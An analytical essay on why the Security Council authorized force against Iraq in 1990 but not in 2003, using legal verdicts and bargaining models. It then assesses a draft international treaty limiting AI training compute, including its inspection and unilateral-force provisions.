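White (2004) went further in *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq*, arguing that the power to authorize force against distant threats belongs to the Council as a body and not to its members, who must not misconstrue its will when they interpret its resolutions. The Council arguably had no single will about force on 8 November, but this supports White's argument more than it weakens it if states need a positive decision before they can attack.

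The 2003 war also had defenders outside government. An article in Policy Options, a Canadian journal, argued that the Council had only suspended the Gulf War in 1991, and that critics of the 2003 war had accepted a decade of bombing under the same resolutions. The second claim is wrong, because Russia and China had condemned the 1998 strikes as illegal. Fry relies instead on the clause in Resolution 686 that kept the authorization to use force valid during the provisional ceasefire. He argues that Iraq never met that resolution's conditions and that the Council never expressly withdrew the authorization, so it did not need to be revived. But the conditions mostly concerned Kuwait, including its missing people and stolen property, which makes them a strange legal ground for an invasion to disarm Iraq. The Council also left the clause out of Resolution 687.

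When the invasion began, the United States, Britain and Australia each wrote to the Council to justify it. All three relied mainly on earlier resolutions rather than on the broad doctrine of self-defence in Yoo's opinion.

### Later verdicts

Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, warned on 10 March 2003 that an attack without the Council's approval would not conform to the Charter. When a BBC interviewer pressed him in September 2004, he said the invasion "was illegal". The British and Australian governments rejected this. A secretary-general cannot rule on the law for member states, and Annan's predecessor had endorsed the 1993 strikes on the basis of the same 1990 authorization. Annan's opinion nevertheless matched that of most international lawyers who wrote about the war.

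The Netherlands gave the invasion political but not military support. In January 2010, a committee of inquiry under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, reported that the war had no adequate mandate in international law. It found that no one could reasonably read Resolution 1441 as permitting individual states to use force to make Iraq comply. It also found that the foreign ministry had settled the policy in a short meeting in August 2002 and fitted the legal arguments to it afterwards. The prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, first resisted the conclusion about the mandate, then accepted that a more adequate legal mandate would have been needed.

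The British inquiry published its report in July 2016, seven years after it began. It expressed no view on whether the war was legal, a question it left to an international court. But its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, called the way the government had decided there was a legal basis "far from satisfactory". The inquiry could not establish on what grounds Blair had told Goldsmith that Iraq was in further breach. It also concluded that war in March 2003 was not a last resort, because inspections could have continued.

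Blair and Straw had said they were acting to uphold the Council's authority, but the inquiry found that, without a majority in favour of military action, Britain was "undermining the Security Council's authority". Blix had said much the same in a February 2004 speech that White quotes. Blair had already argued to his party in October 2002 that the UN would destroy its own authority if it recognized a danger and then did not deal with it. That argument has some force against a Council that does nothing, but in March 2003 most members wanted inspections to continue, and the inspectors were asking for months, not years. The inquiry based its finding on the lack of a majority, so it is unclear how it would have judged a war that nine members supported and one permanent member vetoed.

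## Why governments approved force in 1990 and withheld it in 2003

In November 1990, twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to authorize force against Iraq. In March 2003, the United States and Britain could count on only four votes, including their own. The voting rules and the five permanent seats were the same, and Iraq was much weaker than it had been in 1990. Washington first had to decide whether to ask for approval, and other governments then had to decide whether to give it. Both decisions need explaining, though scholars have written more about the first.

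### What a strong state gains by asking

The United States did not need most of its allies to win in 1991. *Coercion Through IOs*, Thompson's 2006 article on why strong states take coercive plans to international organizations, reports that the vast majority of the troops and equipment were American and that the rest of the coalition was a significant burden. President George H. W. Bush and his advisers went to the Council for political support. One official conceded at the time that their efforts "did not flow from lofty principles of international unity".

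Thompson argues that governments sought the Council's approval to make their stated aims credible. Any government about to attack another will claim that its aims are limited. A government whose aims really are limited can support that claim by accepting constraints that a more ambitious one would refuse. It gives up some of its options, bargains over wording, waits for a vote, and lets states that do not share its interests watch what it does afterwards. Foreign leaders who see it accept these constraints have less reason to fear it. Their publics mostly do not follow distant crises closely, so they use the Council's vote as a shortcut for judging whether a war is justified and likely to turn out well. Approval therefore makes it easier for their leaders to help.

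The shortcut works only if the Council includes more than the attacker's friends. Thompson borrows this point from research on committees in the US Congress. A legislature learns most from a committee whose members disagree with one another and whose average view is close to that of the whole chamber. The Council roughly fits that description, unlike a coalition of volunteers, whose members joined because they already agreed.

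The 1991 war fits this account well. Almost forty countries sent personnel, and Japan paid the United States about $10 billion and Germany about $6.5 billion, though neither sent combat troops to the Gulf. By contrast, after the United States bombed a chemical plant in Sudan on its own in 1998, an American policymaker told Thompson that the attack had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". In a January 2003 poll, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. Ku (2006), in *Legitimacy as an Assessment of Existing Legal Standards*, adds that the United States had by then rejected the Mine Ban Treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the International Criminal Court. Other governments doubted that anything would restrain the United States.

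It is hard to say how much of the support in 1991 came from the vote itself. Iraq had annexed a member of the United Nations, so the war would have attracted more help than the 2003 invasion even without a resolution. Washington also accepted only fairly light constraints. Resolution 678 set almost no limits in writing, so Washington mainly had to spend months on diplomacy, wait for a deadline 47 days away, and keep its aim centred on Kuwait. It did keep to that aim, and in *A World Transformed* (1998), Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, gave the UN mandate as one reason for not occupying Iraq.

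Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, doubts that governments want an independent judgement from the Council. He thinks they want political reassurance about a war's consequences and a way to coordinate with one another. Many governments may want American power to have limits but also want to keep trading and cooperating with the United States. A government that resists alone damages its relations with Washington and changes nothing. Withholding help together would have more effect, but each government needs to know when the others will do it. A Council vote is public, and each government knows the others have seen it, so they can all treat it as marking the limit.

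After the invasion, Washington struggled to find peacekeepers and money for Iraq. In July 2003 India declined an American request for a division of troops but said it could reconsider with an explicit UN mandate. The Council unanimously authorized a multinational force that October in Resolution 1511, and India still stayed out. India may have used the missing mandate partly as a polite excuse, although Iraq had also become more dangerous by October.

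Ku recounts that on the eve of the war, the American lawyer Anne-Marie Slaughter wrote that an invasion without a Security Council vote authorizing it might prove "illegal but legitimate", depending on whether the coalition found weapons, whether Iraqis welcomed it, and whether it returned quickly to the UN. A year later she concluded that the war was both illegal and illegitimate.

Thompson's and Voeten's accounts make different predictions about what happens when Council members are rewarded for their votes. If people treat the Council's vote as a fairly neutral opinion, as Thompson argues, it should lose value once they learn of the rewards. If governments use the vote to coordinate, as Voeten argues, rewards should matter much less. Journalists reported the diplomatic and financial benefits that China and the Soviet Union received in 1990, and the coalition held together. That slightly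 favours Voeten, but few members of the public were probably following news of benefits such as World Bank loans to China.

### When a reluctant member votes yes

Both accounts explain why a strong state would want approval better than they explain why a Council member that dislikes the war would give it. That decision depends largely on what the member expects to happen if it refuses. A small game with invented payoffs shows how.

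A strong state wants to use force, and a Security Council member with a veto would prefer that it did not. The member either approves a mandate or vetoes it. After a veto, the strong state can act alone or drop the plan. The strong state values getting everything it wants at 8 and getting a limited version at 5. If it acts alone, it also loses political support worth either 5 or 10, and only the strong state knows which.

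| Outcome | Strong state | Member with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| No force | 0 | 0 |
| Force under a mandate with real limits | 5 | −2 |
| Force without a mandate, political cost of 5 | 3 | −6 |
| Force without a mandate, political cost of 10 | −2 | −6 |
| Force under a mandate without limits | 8 | −7 |

Suppose the political cost is 5. The strong state would act even after a veto, because acting gives it 3 and dropping the plan gives it 0. A member that knows this will approve the limited mandate and lose 2 instead of 6. The strong state also prefers this compromise, which gives it 5 instead of 3. If the political cost is 10, the strong state would drop the plan after a veto, so a member that knows this will veto the plan and lose nothing.

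The member usually has to guess how likely the strong state is to act without approval. Its expected loss from a veto is 6 times that probability, and its loss from approval is 2, so it should approve the limited mandate if it thinks the probability is above one-third. If it guesses too low, it vetoes and the strong state goes ahead, which leaves both worse off than the compromise would have. If it guesses too high, it approves a war that would not otherwise have happened. A strong state therefore benefits from looking determined. It also benefits from having a plausible legal excuse for acting alone, which reduces the political damage, and the revival argument gave Washington one.

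In the last row, however, the mandate does not limit the war. The member suffers the same 6 as it would from a war without a mandate, and loses another 1 by sharing the blame, so it is better off vetoing even if the war is certain to happen.

In November 1990 the Soviet Union and China had good reason to think that a veto would not stop a war, because the United States and Britain had claimed since August that collective self-defence already allowed them to fight one. By letting the resolution pass, they got a deadline that left time for diplomacy and an aim that most governments shared. In November 2002 France and Russia faced similar American threats. They got inspectors back into Iraq, a promise that the Council would meet again, and the removal of the phrase "all necessary means" from the draft.

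The draft resolution of March 2003 offered other Council members very little. It would have put no limits on the conduct or aims of the invasion, and the United States had already chosen a date for it. A later deadline tied to the inspectors' findings would have been a real concession and might have won some votes, but the White House had already rejected Chile's request for more time. France could expect the same war whether or not it used its veto, so in the game it has no reason to approve.

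The game also helps explain why the United States and Britain did not seek a vote before bombing Iraq in December 1998. The political damage from a three-day raid was small enough for them to act alone, and a public Russian or Chinese veto would have increased it.

Real votes are more complicated than this, since a resolution also needs nine votes in favor and no elected member can block one alone. An elected member often cannot change whether a war happens, so it may care more about how its vote looks at home.

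### Payments and contracts

In the game, a member that is certain the war will happen anyway will approve an unlimited mandate in return for a payment worth more than 1. If its veto would prevent the war, the payment must be worth more than 7. Small payments should therefore have been enough to win votes in March 2003, when few governments doubted that the United States would invade.

The best evidence that Washington pays for votes is still the 59 per cent rise in US aid that Kuziemko and Werker found for developing countries with elected seats. The aid falls back when the country leaves the Council, which is hard to explain by its needs or policies. *The Political Economy of the United Nations Security Council*, by James Raymond Vreeland and Axel Dreher, describes favours to elected members from Japan and Germany as well as the United States, some of them channelled through the International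 Monetary Fund and the World Bank. These are average effects, and they could reflect efforts to buy general goodwill as much as particular votes. They also concern only elected members, not the five that hold vetoes.

In 2003 the United States had plenty to offer undecided members of the Security Council. Chile was waiting to sign a free-trade agreement, and Mexico sent most of its exports to the United States. None of the six undecided members promised their votes. Turkey, which was not on the Council, also turned down American aid. The United States still signed the agreement with Chile that June, so the punishment for refusing was not severe. Payments seem to have helped in 1990 because most governments already wanted Iraq out of Kuwait and only had to accept the use of force. They worked much less well on governments whose voters opposed the war.

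Commercial interests are a weaker explanation. The Soviet Union and France had been Saddam's main arms suppliers for years and he owed both of them billions, yet both voted to authorize force in 1990. Russia and France had oil interests to protect when they opposed force in 2003, but Germany, Chile and Mexico also opposed it with much less at stake in Iraq.

Opposing the war was also a poor way to win business once an American victory looked likely. In December 2003 the Pentagon limited the main reconstruction contracts, worth $18.6 billion, to companies from countries that had supported the coalition, which shut out French, German and Russian firms. A government that cared mostly about contracts would have tried to trade its vote for a share of the post-war business. Russia and France may have hoped to prevent the war, but by March 2003 they were unlikely to succeed.

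### Hidden weapons and preventive war

Governments could see without secret intelligence that Iraq had occupied Kuwait in 1990, but in 2003 they had to judge the danger from weapons that nobody had found. According to Ku, opponents of the war argued that the renewed inspections had begun to disarm Iraq, while the United States and Britain held that anything short of immediate and complete compliance made regime change necessary.

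Governments disagreed less about Iraq's weapons than about how much risk justified a war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb 2023), a survey of two decades of scholarship, summarizes the view that few analysts, even in countries that opposed the war, realized how little Iraq was doing. Most of the governments involved thought Iraq might be hiding something.

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro model this choice in "Known Unknowns". They treat nuclear weapons as an investment that takes time to pay off. If a rival were certain to detect a weapons program, it could credibly threaten to attack as soon as the work began, because it would prefer war to facing a nuclear-armed enemy. The state considering the program would then not start it. Under perfect information, the model therefore always leads to peace, however large the potential shift in power. War becomes possible when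 the rival might not detect the program in time.

Suppose that a war would do the United States 10 units of harm and an Iraqi bomb would do it 100 (invented numbers). War is then worthwhile for Washington if it thinks the chance that Iraq is building a bomb is above 10 per cent. But if Iraq expected an attack, building would be pointless, and if Washington were sure that Iraq was not building, it would not attack. When neither can see what the other is doing, neither can settle on one course. In the simplest version of the game, Iraq builds 10 per cent of the time, just enough to leave Washington undecided, and Washington sometimes attacks. Because Washington cannot tell when Iraq is building, nine out of ten of its attacks would hit an Iraq that was building nothing. That share would be even higher if war did less harm or the bomb did more.

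Washington did have some information, so the nine in ten is not a literal estimate, but the general result still helps explain 2003. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the attacks of September 2001 made the Bush administration doubt that it could detect threats in time and worry that Iraq might give a bomb to terrorists. North Korea had a real nuclear weapons programme, but it could have inflicted terrible damage on the United States and its allies with conventional weapons. Attacking it would have done far more harm than attacking Iraq, and a North Korean bomb would have changed less, because Washington already had few options there.

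The model also shows how allies could read the same reports and reach different conclusions. Suppose Germany or Chile expected to lose 20 from an Iraqi bomb, the United States expected to lose 100, and each expected to lose 10 from a war. Germany or Chile would need to be more than 50 per cent sure before it supported a war, while the United States would need only 10 per cent. More evidence would settle such a disagreement only if it changed the probability a great deal, and the inspectors could not produce such evidence in sixteen weeks. Governments that worry about a hidden AI project could split in the same way, particularly if one of them expected to lose the most from a rival's sudden lead.

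Spaniel, then a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, objected that imperfect information did not cause the war. He argued that inspections help even when they cannot reveal everything, because they keep a government from building weapons in the easiest places, which makes the weapons more expensive. The government is then easier to persuade with concessions, and its promise not to build is easier to believe. Once about 100,000 American troops had arrived in Kuwait, Saddam knew that the threat was serious, and by Hans Blix's account his officials became almost frantic to cooperate. Spaniel thinks that if uncertainty had been the problem, that was the time for Washington to negotiate, but it ignored the change and invaded.

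Debs and Monteiro replied that Blix's reports to the Council remained ambiguous up to the war, and that his more favourable description came from a later memoir. They called the invasion a mistaken war rather than an accidental one. They also argued that even if Washington had known in March 2003 that Iraq had no weapons programmes, it might have attacked for fear of missing a future one.

That last argument makes their explanation harder to test, because it implies that no inspection result could have prevented the war. It is also awkward for them because the inspectors' findings were clearest on the nuclear file. Still, if France or Chile had reason to think that Washington would reject any result the inspectors could deliver, a short extension of the deadline would not have been much of a compromise.

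### Security or dominance

Scholars still disagree about why the United States wanted the war, and Stieb divides them into two schools. The security school, which includes Melvyn Leffler, Robert Jervis, and Debs and Monteiro, thinks the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the country after the September 2001 attacks. In this view, officials made mistakes and exaggerated, but they believed Iraq had weapons and might pass them to terrorists. The hegemony school, which includes Ahsan Butt, Stephen Walt and Andrew Bacevich, thinks the main aim was to preserve or extend American dominance, and that the weapons were largely a pretext.

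Butt argues that Washington wanted a war that would restore its reputation for overwhelming power, and that Iraq was a convenient target because it was weak, isolated and unpopular. He cites defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who said on 11 September 2001 that the United States needed to bomb something other than Afghanistan to prove that it was "big and strong". Others point to a 1992 Pentagon planning document, written when Dick Cheney was defence secretary, which aimed to prevent the rise of any new rival. Walt, Bacevich and others put more weight on the wish to spread democracy and markets. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that he doubted whether the weapons were the main cause of the war.

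Scholars in the security school reply that American power and idealism had existed for a decade without leading to an invasion. Hakan Tunc adds that removing such a minor rival would not have changed the global balance of power. But this school relies heavily on interviews and memoirs, and former officials have an obvious interest in presenting the war as self-defence. Stieb suggests that the schools may answer different questions, since dominance helps explain why Washington chose Iraq over North Korea or Iran, while the 2001 attacks explain why it acted when it did. Some scholars add oil or the protection of Israel as motives, but he calls these explanations controversial.

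Other governments could decide how to vote without settling this argument. They needed only to suspect that disarmament was not the whole aim, and American officials had been saying for years that they wanted Saddam gone. Thompson quotes the political scientist Shibley Telhami, who said that people in the Middle East asked themselves after the invasion "which country will be next". In 1990 Washington could point to a clear goal, restoring Kuwait's government. In 2003, even if Washington sincerely wanted security, war implied an occupation of unknown length, and the Bush administration had declared a general right to fight preventive wars.

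### The explanations compared

The table compares each explanation with four decisions. It has no separate rows for the debate over American motives or the preventive-war model, because they mainly explain what Washington wanted.

| Explanation | November 1990: force authorized | December 1998: strikes without a vote | November 2002: inspections agreed, force left open | March 2003: no majority for force |
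|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance and limits on American power | Fits: the aim was to free Kuwait | Partly fits: six members objected, but at little cost to Washington | Fits: the Council would meet again before any war | Fits: the war's aims and aftermath looked open-ended |
| Signal of limited aims | Fits: Washington waited and accepted a narrow aim | Partly fits: it skipped the Council and got little support | Fits: it gave up "all necessary means" | Fits: it had already chosen a date |
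| Side payments | Partly fits: China and the Soviet Union gained, but Yemen still voted no | Does not apply: there was no vote to buy | Weak: Syria voted yes without a known reward | Fails: the six undecided members never committed |
| Judgement of the threat and evidence | Fits: the occupation was visible to all | Partly fits: few defended Iraq, but the inspectors' reports differed | Fits: all wanted inspectors back | Fits: the inspectors wanted more months |
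| Commercial interests | Fails: two of Iraq's creditors voted for force | Weak: Russia objected, but so did Kenya and Sweden | Unclear: inspections could also have led to the end of sanctions | Partly fits: covers France and Russia, but not Germany, Chile or Mexico |
| Bargaining with a state able to act alone | Fits: a veto probably would not have prevented war | Fits: a short raid was cheap to carry out alone | Fits: refusal risked a war without inspections | Fits: the draft put no limits on the war |

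Commercial interests were not the deciding factor, though they may have made France and Russia more stubborn. Side payments played only a supplementary role. They can win over a government that is close to agreeing, and they probably made the 1990 majority larger.

Bargaining and members' judgement of the threat together explain most of the votes. In 1990 members thought the danger was real, expected a war anyway, and could approve one with an aim they shared. In March 2003 most members thought inspections could deal with the danger, and approval would have given them no control over the war. It is hard to say whether bargaining or the threat mattered more. If inspectors had found a working anthrax factory in February 2003, several undecided governments would probably have voted yes. If Washington had accepted a deadline in the autumn and let the inspectors decide whether Iraq had met it,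 some might have voted yes without such a discovery.

Voeten's and Thompson's explanations of what Washington gained in 1990 and lost in 2003 both remain plausible, and four decisions are too few to choose between them. The bargaining account is also hard to test. Nobody can observe what a government thought would happen after a veto, so it is easy to pick beliefs that fit the result.

The Kosovo war of 1999 is a useful check because it did not involve Iraq. NATO bombed Serbia without the Council's approval, knowing that Russia would have vetoed it. Two days into the campaign, the Council rejected a Russian draft condemning the attack by 12 votes to 3. Russia's refusal fits the game if it expected no real control over the bombing in return for its vote. But NATO kept its nineteen members together and met little coordinated resistance, so governments can sometimes find reassurance without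 a Council vote. In March 2003 the United States had none of the sources of reassurance present in Kosovo: a regional alliance behind the action, a visible humanitarian crisis, and a campaign that was not aimed at occupying the country.

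## AI treaty proposals that borrow from the Iraq case

Governments that want to limit AI could try to settle in a treaty what the Security Council left open in 1991: who finds a breach, who may respond, and when the response ends. One detailed attempt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. They offer it as an example for negotiators and accept that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it. Each of its fifteen articles has a commentary on precedents, and the commentary on the use of force cites UNSCOM and Operation Desert Fox.

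### What the draft would prohibit

The drafters want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they limit the computation used in training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trained a model made before the agreement. Other runs above 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

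By the drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the main limit by mid-2025. To make the limit enforceable, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. The parties would also ban research on more efficient training methods, because such research has cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's runs of 10^25 in about two years.

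Under Article II, the parties would assume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to create superintelligence. They would not have to argue about motives, much as the 150-kilometre limit made a missile illegal whatever Iraq wanted it for. But a company that had miscounted would face the same presumption as a state racing for military dominance, which matters because of what other states could then do to them.

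### How the coalition would handle a suspected breach

An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would run the agreement and could admit other states later. It would decide by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A secretariat called the Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring. In an emergency, its director-general could tighten the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

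Any party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the Executive Council agreed, the host state would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. The host would have a say in who the inspectors were and would not have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Iraq had none of these protections. It had accepted what New Lines Magazine describes as "anytime anywhere" inspections.

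The drafters took this idea from the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that an inspection under the convention goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the AI draft, an inspection goes ahead only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. The United States and China could each block inspections of their own data centres, because the draft does not require members to abstain in their own cases.

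Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on challenge inspections has not made governments willing to accuse each other. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, report that states have not requested these inspections when a great power backed the suspected violator. They suggest that unusual patterns of computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so no government has to make the accusation.

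Washington and Beijing would each use their own intelligence services to verify what the other was doing, so neither would have to rely on the Executive Council. The technical body would also give both governments everything it learned, unfiltered. UNMOVIC, by contrast, accepted intelligence from governments but gave none back, because of the spying scandal that had damaged UNSCOM. The Intercept (2015) argued that the United States had routinely used inspections in Iraq to uncover legitimate military secrets, target Iraq's forces and try to overthrow its government. The draft would have inspectors report only what is relevant to the agreement, but it is hard to see how that limit could hold if two rival governments received everything the technical body learned.

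Under Article XI, a state accused of a violation by another party must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within 5 days, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the complaint remains unresolved, the Executive Council can gather evidence. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. The drafters hope that these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling.

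### Article XII

Under Article XII of the draft treaty, any single party could take "Protective Actions" if it had "credible evidence" that a state or other actor was working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits, or was about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a government would first have to try other measures, such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

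The government taking the action would issue a public statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action as a pretext for regime change or for seizing territory or resources, and it could not occupy territory permanently. Other parties would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would then review the action, and if it found the action unnecessary or disproportionate, it could impose the same penalties as for any other violation.

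The article applies to states that never signed the agreement and to those that leave it. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and would remain a possible target afterwards. Scher and his co-authors cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, three years after the country announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

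The drafters ground this power in Article 51 of the UN Charter, on self-defence, and add that superintelligence may develop too fast for states to wait. John Yoo's 2002 opinion on Iraq also relied on anticipatory self-defence, but he required an imminent threat. Article XII requires only that the forbidden AI work be imminent, and since anyone who exceeds the limits is presumed to be seeking superintelligence, a single oversized training run could meet that condition. Signatories could accept this reading among themselves, at least politically, but a state that had not signed could point out that the Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack.

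### The two systems side by side

The table compares the arrangements for Iraq with those in the draft.

| Part | Iraq, 1991–2003 | The draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the duty | Security Council resolutions, accepted after a military defeat | A treaty, although its penalties also reach non-members |
| Who inspects | UNSCOM, then UNMOVIC, with the IAEA; any site without notice | Coalition staff with American and Chinese inspectors; suspected sites only with the Executive Council's consent |
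| Who finds the breach | The Security Council, although Washington claimed this right too | The Executive Council, or the acting state if it uses Article XII |
| Who authorizes force | The Security Council in 1990; governments disputed whether this still applied after the ceasefire | The treaty, in advance, for any party |
| What must come first | No fixed order | Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, unless time is short |
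| What is ruled out | Almost nothing in the 1990 authorization | Regime change, annexation, permanent occupation and wider military aims |
| What ends the action | No end date | The coalition certifies that the work has stopped, the target gives up its chips, or the acting state decides that the threat is over |
| Who reviews it | The Security Council, where the attackers had vetoes | The Executive Council, by consensus |
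| What ends the limits | A Security Council decision, open to veto | An amendment, which needs consensus in the Executive Council |

The draft improves most on the Iraq resolutions by limiting the aims of an attack. Burns Weston's main complaint about Resolution 678 was that it set no such limits, and in 2003 many governments suspected that disarmament was a cover for removing Saddam. A government acting under Article XII would at least have to state its targets and its conditions for stopping before others judged it. But that government could also decide for itself when to end the action, so after bombing a data centre it could presumably decide that the threat remained.

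The review would also do little to restrain the two leading powers. Every proactive decision of the Executive Council needs consensus, and a finding that a strike was unjustified appears to count as one. If the United States carried out the strike, it could block that finding, as it could have vetoed any condemnation of Desert Fox. The review might restrain a smaller party such as Israel or India, unless one of the two powers supported that party.

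The agreement would also create a reverse veto. It would have no end date, and the United States or China could keep the limits in place by refusing an amendment, as Washington did with the Iraq embargo. Scher and his co-authors regard this as protection against short-term pressure to relax the rules. They list possible conditions for ending the ban, including a years-long record of success in making AI safe, but leave the details to negotiators. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) rates one such condition, the absence of AI-related incidents, as easy to verify but only moderately accurate as a sign that the limits can be relaxed. It also describes the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, which was to last 15 years unless both sides extended it. A fixed term would stop one country from prolonging the limits alone, but either country could then end them by refusing to extend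 them.

The two systems also differ in their legal basis for enforcement. Charles Duelfer, formerly of UNSCOM, stresses in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* that the 1991 resolution was a ceasefire, not a peace treaty, which gave Washington and London at least an argument for resuming the war. A government that attacked a data centre in a country at peace would have no earlier authorization to revive, so it would have to rely on the target's consent or self-defence.

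### What Desert Fox is a precedent for

In their commentary on Article XII, Scher and his co-authors describe Iraq as a case of nuclear non-compliance that "eventually led" to the 1998 strikes. But the complaint behind the strikes came from UNSCOM, not the IAEA, which was satisfied with Iraq's cooperation on nuclear matters. The United States and Britain also began bombing before the Security Council had finished discussing the complaint.

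The episode is therefore a precedent for enforcement by individual states, which Article XII provides for. It is poor evidence for authorized enforcement, because the only authorization the attackers could cite was eight years old and concerned Kuwait. The Council did not authorize the drafters' other examples of force and sabotage, which are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly a joint operation by the United States and Israel, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Of the measures against Iran that the commentary describes, only the sanctions came from the Council.

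Desert Fox would probably not have met the draft's conditions. The United States and Britain could point to credible evidence in Richard Butler's report, and sanctions had been in place for eight years. But Kofi Annan had just offered the Security Council other options, so force was not clearly the last resort. Most of the targets were not weapons plants, and regime change had just become official American policy, although the strikes did not attempt it.

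The draft says that precedents demonstrate that governments can do something, "not that it will be effective". That is a reasonable limit, and Desert Fox is a precedent in that sense. Its effects still matter to anyone considering similar strikes, mainly because inspectors then stayed out of Iraq for almost four years. The IAEA also withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the strikes began in June 2025. Losing inspectors would be even more damaging under the AI draft, which relies on them at data centres until chips can report reliably on their own use. The draft estimates that this could take two to five years to develop, and longer to put into practice. If a host state expelled the inspectors after a strike on one site, the coalition would also lose sight of all the state's other sites.

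A strike on a data centre might work better than one on a missile plant. Iraq could rebuild its missile plants largely by itself, but a country under embargo would struggle to replace the most advanced AI chips. Almost all of them come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes.

The Washington Institute's assessment of UNSCOM reached almost the opposite conclusion from Article XII. It attributed UNSCOM's weakness to shaky political support, and held that inspections had to be international because a national approach "cannot succeed". That judgement was about inspections, not air strikes, but air strikes ended the inspections in Iraq.

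### A 29-day training run

The draft's deadlines might leave little time. Suppose a developer starts a training run of 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit, on 10,000 H100 chips. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, of which the developer gets about 40 per cent in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, and passes the legal limit on the third day.

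Suppose another government notices on that day and complains at once. The developer's host state must explain itself by day 8. If the Executive Council approves a challenge inspection the same day, inspectors enter on day 9, when the run is nearly a third complete. That leaves 20 days to agree on a response and make it work.

Resolution 1441 took about eight weeks to negotiate, and the developer could have almost finished a second run in that time. The Security Council can move faster when its members agree. In 1990 it imposed the embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait, but it took another 115 days to authorize force. In December 1998 the United States and Britain did not ask for a vote, and they began bombing the day after the Council received Butler's report.

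The length of the run depends on the number of chips. The last column of the table gives the drafters' judgement of how easily governments could find a data centre of each size.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the 10^24 limit | Time to reach 10^25 | Finding the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9 to 10 months | Unclear |
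| 100 | 9 to 10 months | 8 years | Possibly quite difficult |

A developer with a large cluster would be easy to find but hard to stop in time. A developer with a smaller cluster might go unnoticed for months. Sanctions would be too slow in either case. Iraq accepted the ceasefire terms only after eight months under embargo and defeat in a war. Almost any forbidden run on a large cluster would count as a "time-sensitive situation", so the acting government could skip the gentler steps that Article XII otherwise requires.

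But the training run is only the last stage of a forbidden project. The developer first has to obtain 10,000 chips and a building with enough power, which takes far longer than a month. Under the draft, governments would track chip sales, receive updated registers every 90 days and approve each transfer of chips. If a state refused to declare a large cluster, the coalition could begin sanctions long before any training started. At a declared site, inspectors should notice a forbidden run quickly. The timing problem is worst when a state openly breaks the agreement using chips it already has, and Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that critics might find this breakout time too short. They estimate that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen it to a decade or more, but everyone would lose the permitted uses of AI.

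Finishing the training run would not necessarily be a catastrophe either. By mid-2025, several dozen models had already passed the proposed limit without causing one. Governments would be deciding whether to bomb a data centre because a developer had exceeded a precautionary limit, and some would surely ask for evidence that the new model was dangerous. Iraq's Al Samoud-2 missiles also exceeded a numerical limit, and most members of the Security Council were content to have inspectors destroy them.

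### Bodies that report and chips that switch off

Most proposals for an AI inspectorate copy the IAEA, which can inspect and report but cannot punish. Wasil and colleagues found the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for using chemical weapons, but Russia protected Syria in the Security Council and stronger measures failed. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Wasil adds that the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official investigation followed. Russia did lose its seat on the OPCW's governing council. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws the lesson that states with vetoes can shield themselves and their allies, and recommends that designers of AI rules find ways to prevent this.

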